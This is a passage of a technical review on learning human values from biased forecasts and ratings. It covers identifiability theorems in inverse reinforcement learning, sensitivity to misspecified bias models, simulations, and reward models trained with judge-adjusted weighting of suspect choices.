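One objection to the theorem is that people recognise each other's mistakes all the time. If a student studies hard for an exam and then goes to the wrong building, nobody concludes that she wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do this, and note that their judgments often match. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that people assign preferences to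 someone in order to satisfy those preferences, which is a different purpose from predicting behaviour.

Building these shared assumptions into a value model would probably rule out the interpretation that a person wants nothing, but it might not correct forecasting errors. People are good at spotting a wrong building because they can see both the goal and the failure, but they are much worse at spotting an exaggerated forecast that they would have made themselves. For example, most healthy people would probably find nothing odd about another healthy person's gloomy forecast of life on dialysis.

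An observer can also narrow the answers by knowing someone's goal in some tasks. Rawat and Rust point out that in chess a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An observer who assumes that a player wants to win can work out which moves were mistakes and learn how the player errs. To apply this to other tasks, the observer must also assume that the player errs in the same way there. Shah and colleagues make this assumption for sufficiently similar tasks, but acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The assumption is doubtful for impact bias, since k varied so much from one event to the next.

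Observers can also assume that people are close to rational. This excludes the sign-flipped pair, because someone close to rational doesn't consistently choose what she likes least. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, planning with the inferred rewards earned on average 85% to 86% of the maximum with this assumption, and between −4% and 3% without it. But the assumption would mislead an observer about the amputation and the pain. The most rational account that fits is the one with no distortion, so the observer would accept the ratings of −8 and −6 as they are.

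Assuming that people are nearly rational also reveals little about how they value the options they don't choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret approaches zero over time, her behaviour reveals her preferred action in each situation but nothing general about the rest of her preferences. The paper proves stronger guarantees for a learner whose choices follow the standard choice formula, because her occasional choices of worse options reveal how much worse she considers them.

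Economists have proved that it is possible to identify what people want by assuming a more specific model of error. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that choices between two options are enough if prices vary and the buyer's inattention takes a particular form. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) recovers a unique ranking from choices among two and three options if people combine two modes of thinking as the model describes. It also notes that people don't necessarily dislike an option they rarely choose. The two-state method for estimating α likewise works only if the projection bias formula is right.

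Assuming a particular model of how people choose does not guarantee a unique explanation of their behaviour. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that, for several models of limited rationality, more than one version of the model can explain the same data, even when the analyst has seen choices from every possible menu. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove a similar result for people who overweight immediate rewards. Even when an observer knows how a person discounts the future, the person's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy.

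Their example of a gym membership shows a further difficulty. A person can buy a membership (reward −1), exercise one step later (−16), and enjoy the benefits one step after that (30). She divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away. Before she buys the membership, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home for 0. After she buys it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home. As with the snack choices, an observer who knows all these numbers still has to decide whether her earlier or later preference counts.

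### Modelling what the rater believes

A result about mistaken beliefs may be the most useful of these for rating imagined futures. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider a person who judges an AI system's behaviour without knowing exactly what it did. They assume she values an outcome as a weighted sum of its features, with fixed weights. Her feedback is based on the features she believes are present, but the true value depends on the features that are actually there. An observer who knows both sets of features may be able to infer the weights from her feedback.

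The same method could apply to forecasts. Suppose a healthy rater believes that 10 days on dialysis would include 6 bad days and 4 good ones, and scores them −2. She believes that 10 days with arthritis would include 3 bad days and 7 good ones, and scores them 4. If a bad day is worth b and a good day is worth g, then:

- 6b + 4g = −2
- 3b + 7g = 4

The solution is b = −1 and g = 1. If dialysis patients actually have 2 bad days and 8 good ones, the corrected score for dialysis is 6, which is higher than her score for arthritis. The developer would also have to correct the arthritis score before comparing the two.

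Lang and Forré prove exactly when this works. Ambiguity remains when the weights can change in a way that leaves all the feedback the same but alters the true value of some outcome. If the rater had believed that both illnesses bring 6 bad days and 4 good ones, the two equations would be identical. Then b = −1 and g = 1 would fit, but so would b = 1 and g = −2, which makes bad days better than good ones. The ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features she believes in are varied enough to cover the real ones.

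The developer has to know the rater's beliefs before starting, and Lang and Forré note that many belief models can fit the same feedback. One such model has a single feature, "goodness", and anyone who knew that model would already know the answer. A model with ordinary features is more useful because a developer can ask the rater how many bad days she expects and compare her answer with patients' records. The calculation still assumes that a bad day matters as much to a patient as to a healthy rater, and that nothing else about dialysis matters to the rater.

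### What a later report of feeling adds

Suppose the rater who scored an amputation at −8 and chronic pain at −6 could experience both conditions, and later reported feelings of −4 and −6. Her reports are new data, because her ratings alone were equally compatible with many other reports. If reported feeling is the standard for true value, k is 2 for the amputation (−8/−4) and 1 for the pain (−6/−6). The correction then reverses her ranking, making the pain worse than the amputation.

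Without that assumption, the βk problem returns in another form. Suppose her report equals the true value multiplied by m, where m is 1 if the report captures everything that matters to her. Her rating is k times the true value, so dividing the rating by the report gives k/m. For the amputation, k/m is 2, which fits either a rater who exaggerated the loss and later reported it fully (k = 2, m = 1) or one who foresaw the loss correctly and later reported only half of it (k = 1, m = 0.5). The woman who would adapt to life without her native language and still mind the loss could be like the second rater. A patient who had begun to use the scale differently could produce the same numbers. More reports of the same kind would measure the ratio more precisely but would not separate k from m.

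Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem covers this case too, because a report is also an action. A complete policy includes how she would rate every possible life beforehand and what she would report after living it. The developer could ask her which answer to trust, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

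The developer also has to choose which report to use, because k can depend on it. For dialysis, k was 1.4 for quality of life and 8 for mood. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that optimising for learned preferences does not measure welfare unless the reward has a structural interpretation, meaning an explicit account of how it relates to people's choices and interests. Choosing which report to use as the standard is part of that account.

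Some questions avoid the dispute. If a researcher asks people to predict the number they will report in a year, the later report is the right answer by definition, so any mismatch is an error. Many of the forecasting experiments ask this kind of question and can therefore measure forecasting errors without a theory of what is good for people. Factual questions about an imagined future, such as how many bad days dialysis brings, also have right answers. A developer could correct a rater's beliefs about these and still let the rater decide how much a bad day matters.

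## Theorems and simulations on using a wrong bias model

A developer who wants to correct forecasts has to assume a bias model and cannot confirm it from behaviour alone. The snack experiment in Amsterdam gave an α that could be off by 0.3, and the values of k for dialysis ran from 1.4 to 8. Any correction will therefore rest on a model that is wrong to some degree. Whether the correction is worth making depends on how much harm a slightly wrong model does.

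For a single score, simple algebra shows when dividing by the wrong k still improves a forecast. Suppose dialysis would lower someone's score by 1 point, but her k is 1.4, so she forecasts a loss of 1.4 and is off by 0.4. Dividing her forecast by 1.2 gives a loss of 1.17, which is off by only 0.17. Dividing it by 3 gives 0.47, which is off by 0.53, worse than the raw forecast. Any divisor between 1 and the true k reduces the error. If the true k is below 2, a divisor above it also helps until it reaches k/(2 − k), about 2.3 here, and larger divisors do harm. If the true k is 2 or more, any divisor above 1 leaves a smaller error than the raw forecast had.

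Projection bias follows a similar rule. Correcting with an α below the true value always improves the forecast, while correcting with one above it does harm once the assumed value exceeds 2α/(1 + α), where α is the true value. If the true α is 0.4, the limit is 0.57, so assuming 0.7 would make the forecast worse. A developer who is unsure of α should err towards a low estimate.

This advice applies to the size of a single score, not to the ranking of several. Suppose a rater doubles the value of both a bigger house (truly worth 2) and a sabbatical (truly worth 1.8). Her ratings of 4 and 3.6 rank them correctly. If the developer knows about the exaggeration only for the house and corrects it, the scores become 2 and 3.6, and the sabbatical wrongly ranks higher. A value model also has to learn thousands of scores at once from people's choices, and researchers have proved more general results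 for that case.

### When a small error in the model stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the assumed model of how a person chooses guarantees a small error in the reward inferred from that person's choices. They studied an observer who picks the reward parameters that make the choices most probable under the assumed model.

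They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the model error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero when the two models give every choice the same probability, and it grows when the assumed model gives a low probability to choices people often make. If a rater picks the house 88% of the time and the assumed model predicts 82%, the divergence is 0.015. If the model predicts 50%, it is 0.33.

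Their first theorem applies to any problem in which the person chooses from a continuous range of actions. It shows that, for any assumed model and data, there is a possible person who differs from that model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. Unlucky sampling doesn't explain this error, because the data contain exactly the actions this person was most likely to take.

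Hong and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of any number from 0 to 1. People whose reward parameter is near 0 like low numbers, and people whose parameter is near 1 like high ones. The observer sees someone choose 1 and infers a parameter near 1. But suppose people with a parameter near 0 also have an enormous fondness for numbers within a tiny window around 1. If the window is narrow enough, they will hardly ever choose a number in it, so the assumed model describes them almost perfectly and fails only on the choice the observer saw.

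This construction needs an adversary who places the error exactly where the data are, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. It also doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because a rater choosing between two futures has only two possible answers, which leaves no tiny window to hide an error in. But in comparisons, a small difference in how often raters pick a future can still imply a large difference in value. With β = 1, picking one future 99% of the time implies a gap of 4.6 points, and picking it 99.9% of the time implies a gap of 6.9. The divergence between two such raters is only 0.007, about half that of the house example, yet the implied gaps differ by 2.3 points.

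The second theorem is more encouraging. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, and on average over datasets:

squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error

Under this condition, the logarithm of any possible choice's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. When the observer adds up these curves for many choices, the total has a single peak and falls away from it at a guaranteed rate. A small error in the model can then move the peak only a short distance.

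Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. They also give a navigation problem on a 3 × 3 grid that breaks this rule. Moving up from the centre is the best action if a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the person move up can't tell which of the two ranges the reward is in, and a slight change in the model could make the inference jump from one to the other.

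### Whether the condition holds for forecasting errors

The simple models of impact bias and projection bias mostly satisfy the condition. In both, the forecast rises linearly with the true value of the future, with slope k for impact bias and 1 − α for projection bias. The logarithm of the logistic function bends downwards everywhere, even when its input is multiplied by a constant. If P is the probability that the rater picks a future over no change, the curvature is (βk)² × P(1 − P) for impact bias and β²(1 − α)² × P(1 − P) for projection bias.

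However, the guarantee is weak if c is small, and c is the smallest curvature anywhere in the range of values the developer considers possible. Suppose a house would improve someone's life by 1 point, her k is 2, and β is 1. She picks the house over no change 88% of the time. A developer who assumes a k of 1.5 infers a value of 1.33, so the squared error is 0.11. If the developer is sure that the true value lies between −2 and 2, c is 0.07 and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.42. If the value could be anywhere from −5 to 5, c is 0.0002 and the limit rises to about 160, which is no help because the squared error in that range can't exceed 100.

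The developer therefore gets a useful guarantee only from comparisons that raters find fairly close. Projection bias weakens the guarantee further, because the factor (1 − α)² falls to 0.36 when α is 0.4, 0.06 when α is 0.75 and zero when α is 1.

Immune neglect, which inflates only forecasts of bad outcomes, is harder to handle. If k is 2 for losses and 1 for gains, the curve for rejecting a future bends upwards at zero, which breaks the condition. This is harmless because each forecast still corresponds to exactly one true value, so the condition is stricter than necessary. But in the experiments by Gilbert and colleagues, people forecasting their distress also did not account for how much room they would have to rationalise. If the forecast stays the same while the true value changes, the curve is flat, c is zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

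The theorem also assumes that a single set of reward parameters fits the data best. A developer who tries to estimate k from the same ratings violates this assumption, because k and the true value appear only as a product. The theorem still applies if the developer takes k from a forecasting experiment and gets it slightly wrong.

Hong and colleagues go further for two specific biases, false beliefs about what one's actions will lead to and short-sightedness. They prove that the model error is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. In their test grids, which have five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the formula for false beliefs multiplies the mistake by 100,000. The bound therefore allows a total mistake of 0.01 in the believed probabilities to produce a divergence of up to 1,000, far more than any error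 that would matter.

The relationship was much gentler in Hong and colleagues' experiments, where the reward error grew less than proportionally with the model error as they varied the degree of overconfidence and of short-sightedness. In the grids, a simulated person can stop at a nearby waypoint or take a longer route past lava to a more rewarding goal, and each move has a 30% chance of going astray. Someone who underestimates this risk heads for the goal more readily, so an observer could mistake her overconfidence for a stronger liking for the goal.

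Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the researchers gradually replaced a model of a skilled pilot with one trained to imitate the players. This is good evidence that a better model of real human error can help. But the researchers had placed the pad themselves, so they could check every inference, whereas a developer has no such check on how good an untried way of life would be.

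### Why Skalse and Abate are less optimistic

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set two standards for comparing an inferred reward function with the true one. Under the lenient standard, the same policies must be best under both, while the strict standard requires both to rank all policies in the same order. They worked out exactly which mistakes an observer with unlimited data can make and still meet each standard.

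If an observer assumes the standard choice formula, the observer meets the lenient standard as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. To meet the strict standard, the observer can be wrong only about β. An observer who assumes that people choose perfectly fails both standards if that assumption is wrong in any way.

A uniform k passes both tests, because it has the same effect as a wrong β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that assuming the wrong level of randomness for a person only rescales the inferred reward. Uneven exaggeration fails both tests when it changes the person's favourite, as it does for the rater who picks the bigger house 73% of the time when a shorter commute would be better for her.

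Skalse and Abate also proved that nearly all natural models fail both standards if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong idea of how actions lead to outcomes. In their next paper, they found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had earlier presumed that it would lead to one.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the pass-or-fail standards with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. By the main theorem about small errors, a model tolerates such errors exactly when very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour. No model in which behaviour changes smoothly with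 reward meets this condition, unless the observer can rule out some reward functions beforehand.

A nearly indifferent rater shows why. With β = 1, she picks the house 50.25% of the time if she values it 0.01 points more than the commute, and 49.75% of the time if she values it 0.01 points less. The two rankings are opposites, so their distance is 1, but her choice rates differ by only half a percentage point. Any bias that shifts her choices by that much can reverse the inferred ranking.

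More surprisingly, Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is roughly the distance of an unrelated reward function. Suppose someone's true factor is 0.90, so that a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of waiting, and the observer assumes 0.91. The observer sees that she doesn't care whether she passes through a certain room. The room may mean nothing to her, or she may gain 910 points on entering and lose 1,000 one step later on leaving, since at a factor of 0.91 the loss counts as 910 and cancels the gain.

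If the observer accepts the second explanation and an AI system plans with the true factor of 0.90, the loss counts as only 900. Each visit seems to bring 10 points, which would outweigh a real preference worth 1 point. Halving the observer's mistake doesn't solve the problem, because rewards twice as large would produce the same 10 points.

This problem affects developers who infer values from careers and house moves, but not those who ask raters to compare whole futures, because the theorem requires actions that affect what happens next. A similar theorem about wrong beliefs is harder to avoid. Suppose a healthy rater expects 10 days on dialysis to include 5 bad days and 5 good ones, but the developer thinks she expects 6 bad and 4 good. In the developer's calculation, adding 200 points to every bad day and subtracting 300 from every good day leaves the total score unchanged, because it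 adds 1,200 points and subtracts 1,200. The same change lowers the total by 500 points for the mix she actually expects.

### How both groups can be right

The two groups' theorems are consistent with each other, but they differ partly in what they count as a large error. For the nearly indifferent rater, Hong and colleagues would record a tiny error of 0.02 points, while Skalse and Abate would record the largest error possible because the order is reversed. Skalse and Abate point out that distance between parameters can also overstate an error, since doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing any decision.

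Neither measure suits every case. If the rater really is nearly indifferent, choosing the wrong option for her loses almost no value, and a measure that counts it as a severe error is too harsh. But a nearly even split can also come from raters who pay little attention, and then the options may differ greatly in value. The distance Skalse and Abate use is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know β.

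Hong and colleagues also assume a unique best-fitting reward, whereas Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have many. The room example depends on this ambiguity, because rewards that cancel out can be added in any amount without changing the fit. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the observer had to find only one number, such as the position of the pad, so rewards of this kind could not arise. Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that their predecessors left mostly unexamined.

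The groups also seek different kinds of guarantee. The bound from Hong and colleagues is an average over datasets at the true reward. The definition used by Skalse and Abate fails if a single pair of reward functions violates it, however strange the pair. They acknowledge this and suggest limiting the analysis to likely reward functions. If the developer knows that no day on dialysis is worth less than −10 or more than 10, the analysis can exclude reward functions that add 200 points to a bad day. But a set that is too narrow may exclude the true reward function, and the developer has to justify the set's limits with something other than the ratings.

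The pessimistic theorems mainly give a developer correcting forecasts a reason not to learn a flexible reward function and a bias model from the same data. The optimistic theorem supports a more modest project with few unknown values, close comparisons, and a k or α measured elsewhere. Even then, Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

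### Simulated people with known values

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the person's values and biases, generates her behaviour, and checks whether an observer can recover the values. The best-known simulations date from 2015 to 2022 and use very small problems.

Evans and colleagues built an algorithm that jointly infers a person's preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation. In one simulation, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is "naive", meaning she expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now, an error closely related to projection bias. Beth, another simulated person, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

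Alice's detour puts limits on how much she values the café, but those limits depend on her discount rate. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her, and she divides a reward by 1 plus the number of steps to it. At the start, the shop is 3 steps away and the café is 5. She sets off for the café, so it must be worth more than 9. At the shop door, with the café still 2 steps away, she goes in for a doughnut, so the café must be worth less than 18. If each step of delay mattered only half as much, the same route would put the café's value between 8.4 and 12. An observer who assumed the wrong discount rate would still see that she prefers the café, but could badly misjudge how strongly.

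Evans and colleagues compared their observer's conclusions with those of human judges. When 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes, they gave the highest scores to explanations based on giving in to temptation and on avoiding it. For the person who went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, 54% of 50 judges inferred a preference for the café, close to the observer's 59%. The judges' figure had a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgment. A better standard matters especially for forecasts, because judges are familiar with temptation but most would probably share a healthy person's mistaken view of dialysis.

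Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn the bias from data instead of assuming one. They simulated twelve people moving around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly. Five each had a different bias: short-sightedness, overconfidence, underconfidence, Alice's kind of temptation, and Beth's kind. The other six matched the first six but sometimes chose worse moves at random. The observer inferred the rewards using a neural network that imitates planning. Shah and colleagues then calculated what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

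| Simulated people | Observer assumes perfect planning | Observer assumes random noise | Observer learns the bias, some rewards known | Observer learns the bias, starting from rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Five with a bias, no noise | 86.4% | 74.8% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Five with a bias and noise | 55.1% | 83.6% | 92.7% | 84.7% |

The top row suggests that learning the bias works better than assuming the wrong one. The other rows, which average the published results for individual simulated people, show that much of this advantage comes from handling noise. For biased people without noise, assuming perfect planning worked as well as learning the bias. For biased people with noise, learning the bias helped a lot only when the observer had first studied 7,000 tasks with known rewards. Without those tasks, it improved on the standard noise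 assumption by about one point.

Shah and colleagues suggest that bias did so little damage because an observer can head straight for the best square once the person has reached it, whatever mistakes she made on the way. But a forecasting error affects which destination she chooses. The woman who overrates the bigger house may plan flawlessly and move in, and an observer would conclude that the house was the best choice for her.

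Learning the bias also lost some reward, because the neural network only approximates planning. For the person who planned perfectly, the network recovered between 86% and 89% of the maximum reward. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning, the figure was 98.1%. The exact calculation also averaged 95% for the five biased people without noise, so it beat the network even though its assumption about them was slightly wrong. It did very badly with some of the noisy people, recovering only 8.7% for one who was otherwise unbiased. Shah and colleagues expect better networks to reduce the loss, and their figures are too old to show how large it would be today.

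When the observer didn't start by assuming that people are close to rational, it recovered almost none of the reward but predicted behaviour better. On new grids, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% when it started with that assumption. The exact calculation, which recovered nearly all the reward, predicted only 26%. Several moves are often equally good, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad model. Still, a developer who chose the observer with the best predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

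### Biases that help and biases that hurt

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan asked how much an observer could learn about a person's values if it knew the person's bias exactly. They changed one part of the planning calculation at a time to produce seven kinds of systematic bias as well as random noise, and tested them on 20 random problems with ten states and two actions. With enough data, every kind except one had some setting that revealed more about those values than perfect planning did.

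Their driving example shows how this can happen. A driver wants to merge into another lane, and the observer must work out which of four sets of values she has, including how much she cares about speed. A driver who looks seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever her values, so watching her reveals almost nothing about them. A driver who looks only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and otherwise merges. An observer who knew how short-sighted this driver was gave her true values a typical probability of 50%. For the far-sighted driver the figure was 25%, which is no better than guessing among the four.

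The exception was prospect bias, in which a person's feelings grow less than proportionally with the size of a gain or loss, and losses may weigh more heavily. It is the closest of these biases to a forecasting error because it alone distorts the rewards themselves. However, it compresses differences between outcomes, while impact bias usually stretches them. Projection bias does compress differences, which makes the rater's choices less informative. With an α of 0.4, for example, a true gap of 2 points between two futures becomes 1.2 if her present tastes favour neither. There is therefore little support for hoping that errors in human forecasts will be useful evidence.

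When the observer wrongly assumed random noise, its inference was sometimes worse than its initial guess. The same can happen with comparisons. Suppose an observer considers only two possibilities, that the house is better than the commute by 1 point or worse by 1 point, and starts out thinking them equally likely. The house is actually worse, but exaggeration makes the rater pick it 73% of the time. After ten choices, seven of them for the house, the observer is 98% sure of the wrong answer, which is worse than the 50% it started with.

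The observer didn't need an exact model. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming noise. Chan and colleagues found a benefit even when the observer confused two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a limited planning horizon. This agrees with the algebra for a single score, where a rough correction in the right direction helps. Impact bias is harder to correct this way because its direction varies, as with the people who felt better than they had expected after both pleasant and unpleasant events.

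### Newer work on real people

Some recent studies use data from people instead of simulations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyses 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a highway-overtaking game. Standard methods assume that people plan indefinitely far ahead. Kim and colleagues instead trained several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, and a separate component that sets each planner's weight in each situation.

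On episodes the system had not seen, this raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 54.9% to 64.7% in the first game and from 62.9% to 71.8% in the second. Measures of how far ahead people looked were also related to their self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. These results are an advance on the simulated grids because they show that a structured model of human limits can describe actual behaviour better than the standard assumption.

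Kim and colleagues' results don't show that the inferred values are closer to the truth. The tests measure prediction and imitation, and in simulations by Shah and colleagues, doing well at these didn't always mean recovering the right values. Kim and colleagues report that their reward function was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so the improvement seems to come mainly from a better account of how people plan. They acknowledge that many combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour.

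Other recent work extends the list of errors an observer can model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers people's attentional biases from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume their behaviour stays fixed over time. Raters who spend months comparing futures may become better forecasters or develop habits, so a k measured in their first week could be wrong by the end. Horter and colleagues cite work by Hong and by Chan as grounds for modelling bias in feedback on language models, where outcomes are far more varied than squares on a grid.

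### What simulated raters leave out

Simulations can show that a method fails even when it has every advantage, and which mistakes are most harmful, but not how common those mistakes are among real raters. A simulated person usually has one bias of a known form, while a real rater may project her present tastes onto the future, overlook the rest of her life and underestimate her ability to adapt, all in the same answer. Overconfidence about slipping on a grid is also a mistake about how to reach a goal, whereas impact bias is a mistake about how the goal will feel once reached. None of these simulations included a person who reaches the goal and enjoys it less than she expected.

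Chan and colleagues explain why researchers can't simply repeat the experiments with people. Researchers can't check an inferred reward without knowing what the participant really values. They could ask her, but her answer may be biased too, and deciding how to correct it requires the bias model they want to test.

A developer could partly test a bias model by asking raters to forecast how they will feel about events they will soon experience, such as a move or a new job, and correcting those forecasts with a k or α estimated from other people and other events. If the corrected forecasts were closer than the raw ones to the feelings the raters later reported, the model would have passed a test on real people. The test would still rely on reported feelings as the standard, and it would provide little evidence about futures that no rater can try.

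## Reward models trained on biased or short-sighted feedback

Researchers tried to recover the values of simulated people who moved around small grids. A value model for imagined futures would have to learn from much more varied feedback, which usually means training a language model on it. Since 2025, several groups have tried to correct faulty feedback, either while training such models or while collecting the ratings.

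### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues published the closest experiment to the proposal in May 2026. It tests their method of lowering β for choices that a language model, acting as a judge, considers biased. If D is the judge's estimate of the probability of bias, then:

β = logistic(steepness × (threshold − D))

The main experiment used a steepness of 30 and a threshold of 0.40, so β falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as D passes the threshold. β is 0.9975 when D is 0.2, 0.5 when D is 0.4, and 0.0025 when D is 0.6.

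In the earlier example of raters who overrate the bigger house, 73 out of 100 pick the house and 27 pick the shorter commute, although the commute is worth 1 point more. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting scores put the house 1 point ahead. With β fixed at 0.5, they put it 2 points ahead, and no other fixed value puts the commute ahead. Suppose instead that the judge gives a D of 0.6 to every choice of the house and 0.2 to every choice of the commute. The 73 choices of the house then hardly affect the fit, and the commute scores 5.7 points higher than the house.

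The adjustment has to be strong enough to outweigh the biased majority. Here the commute wins only if β for the house choices is less than 27/73 (about 37%) of β for the commute choices. If biased choices outnumber correct ones by three to one, the limit is a third, and at five to one it is a fifth.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. The larger set, from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), has 30,000 test cases about decisions managers face. Horter and colleagues used the 29,000 that were not about stereotyping. The smaller set, from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2024), has 205 multiple-choice questions. They reduced each question to two answers, a correct one and one typical of the bias.

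Horter and colleagues simulated the labels rather than collecting human ratings, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on the labels and then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model. They also varied the ratio of biased to correct labels. The table shows how often the trained model chose the correct answer on the larger set.

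| Biased to correct labels | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β on mostly biased labels almost eliminated correct answers, and fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly. This is because a fixed β changes the scale of the scores but not their order, as in the house example.

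The method also raised the accuracy of a second language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. On the smaller set, the adjusted version of Mistral-7B reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for a fixed β. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions this difference could be due to chance.

The judge has to see which answer the rater chose. When Horter and colleagues let β depend only on the situation, accuracy on the smaller set was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. Every label for a question had the same β, so the biased majority still won.

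### Discarding a rating instead of inverting it

In the house example, the adjustment gets the order right but exaggerates the commute's true 1-point advantage nearly sixfold. If the scores have a fixed zero, dividing the house's distorted score of 4 by its k of 2 recovers the gap exactly. After down-weighting, the size of the gap depends on how many choices remain and how sure the judge was. The gap's size matters when a value model weighs a small chance of a large loss against a likely small gain.

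A more serious problem is that the result would be the same even if the raters were right. Suppose the house really is worth 4 points to them, and 73 of them pick it again. The judge still flags their choices, and the commute still wins. The judge's opinion determines the ranking, so the risk of paternalism that Horter and colleagues acknowledge depends on how often the judge is right.

The judge therefore has to identify which of the two answers is the mistake. A general rule that people often exaggerate is not enough, because a rater may exaggerate both futures equally or exaggerate the one she rejects. Across individual biases, the gain from the adjustment depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the adjustment raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was right less than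 55% of the time, close to chance, the gain was at most one point.

Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's estimates. They recalculated β at each noise level but did not train new models. By their measure, the adjustments still did more good than harm when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%. The results for individual biases are better evidence because they come from a trained model, and they suggest that a judge who is nearly guessing does little harm but brings almost no benefit.

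For some biases, the judge for the larger set, a version of Mistral-7B, tended to pick out the correct answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias to find these cases and reverse the estimates. After this step, the judge was right 82.2% of the time. ChatGPT 5.2, which judged the smaller set, was right 98.0% of the time without this correction.

Twenty labels are easy to get when a question has a known answer. For impact bias, each label would require a later report of how someone felt. A single direction would also not be enough, because people overestimate some reactions and underestimate others. If a judge gets the direction right for only half of all events, reversing all its estimates still leaves half of them wrong.

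### Which errors the tests cover

Malberg and colleagues tested 30 biases, none of which is an error about future feelings. They started with a chart of 188 cognitive biases and selected those that management publications mention most often, replacing a few that they could not test or had already covered. The closest are optimism bias (overestimating the chance of a good result), the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) and hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to immediate rewards). A person with all three biases could still correctly predict how success would feel.

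Their list also includes the endowment effect, the gap between owners' and buyers' prices in the mug experiment. This gap involves a forecasting error only when people predict the price they would set in the other role. The eight biases in the smaller set, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, don't concern feelings either.

Still, the design of the larger set could work for projection bias. In its test of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, a manager decides what share of a budget to spend on an advertising campaign. One version first asks whether she intends to spend more than 87%. That number is irrelevant, so if it changes her answer, she has made an error, even though nobody knows the ideal share. Present hunger is just as irrelevant to choosing a snack for next week. A developer could ask both hungry and full raters to choose that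 snack, as Read and van Leeuwen did, and treat any difference as an error without deciding which snack is best.

Impact bias doesn't offer a similar detail to vary, so the developer would still need evidence from people who have experienced the event.

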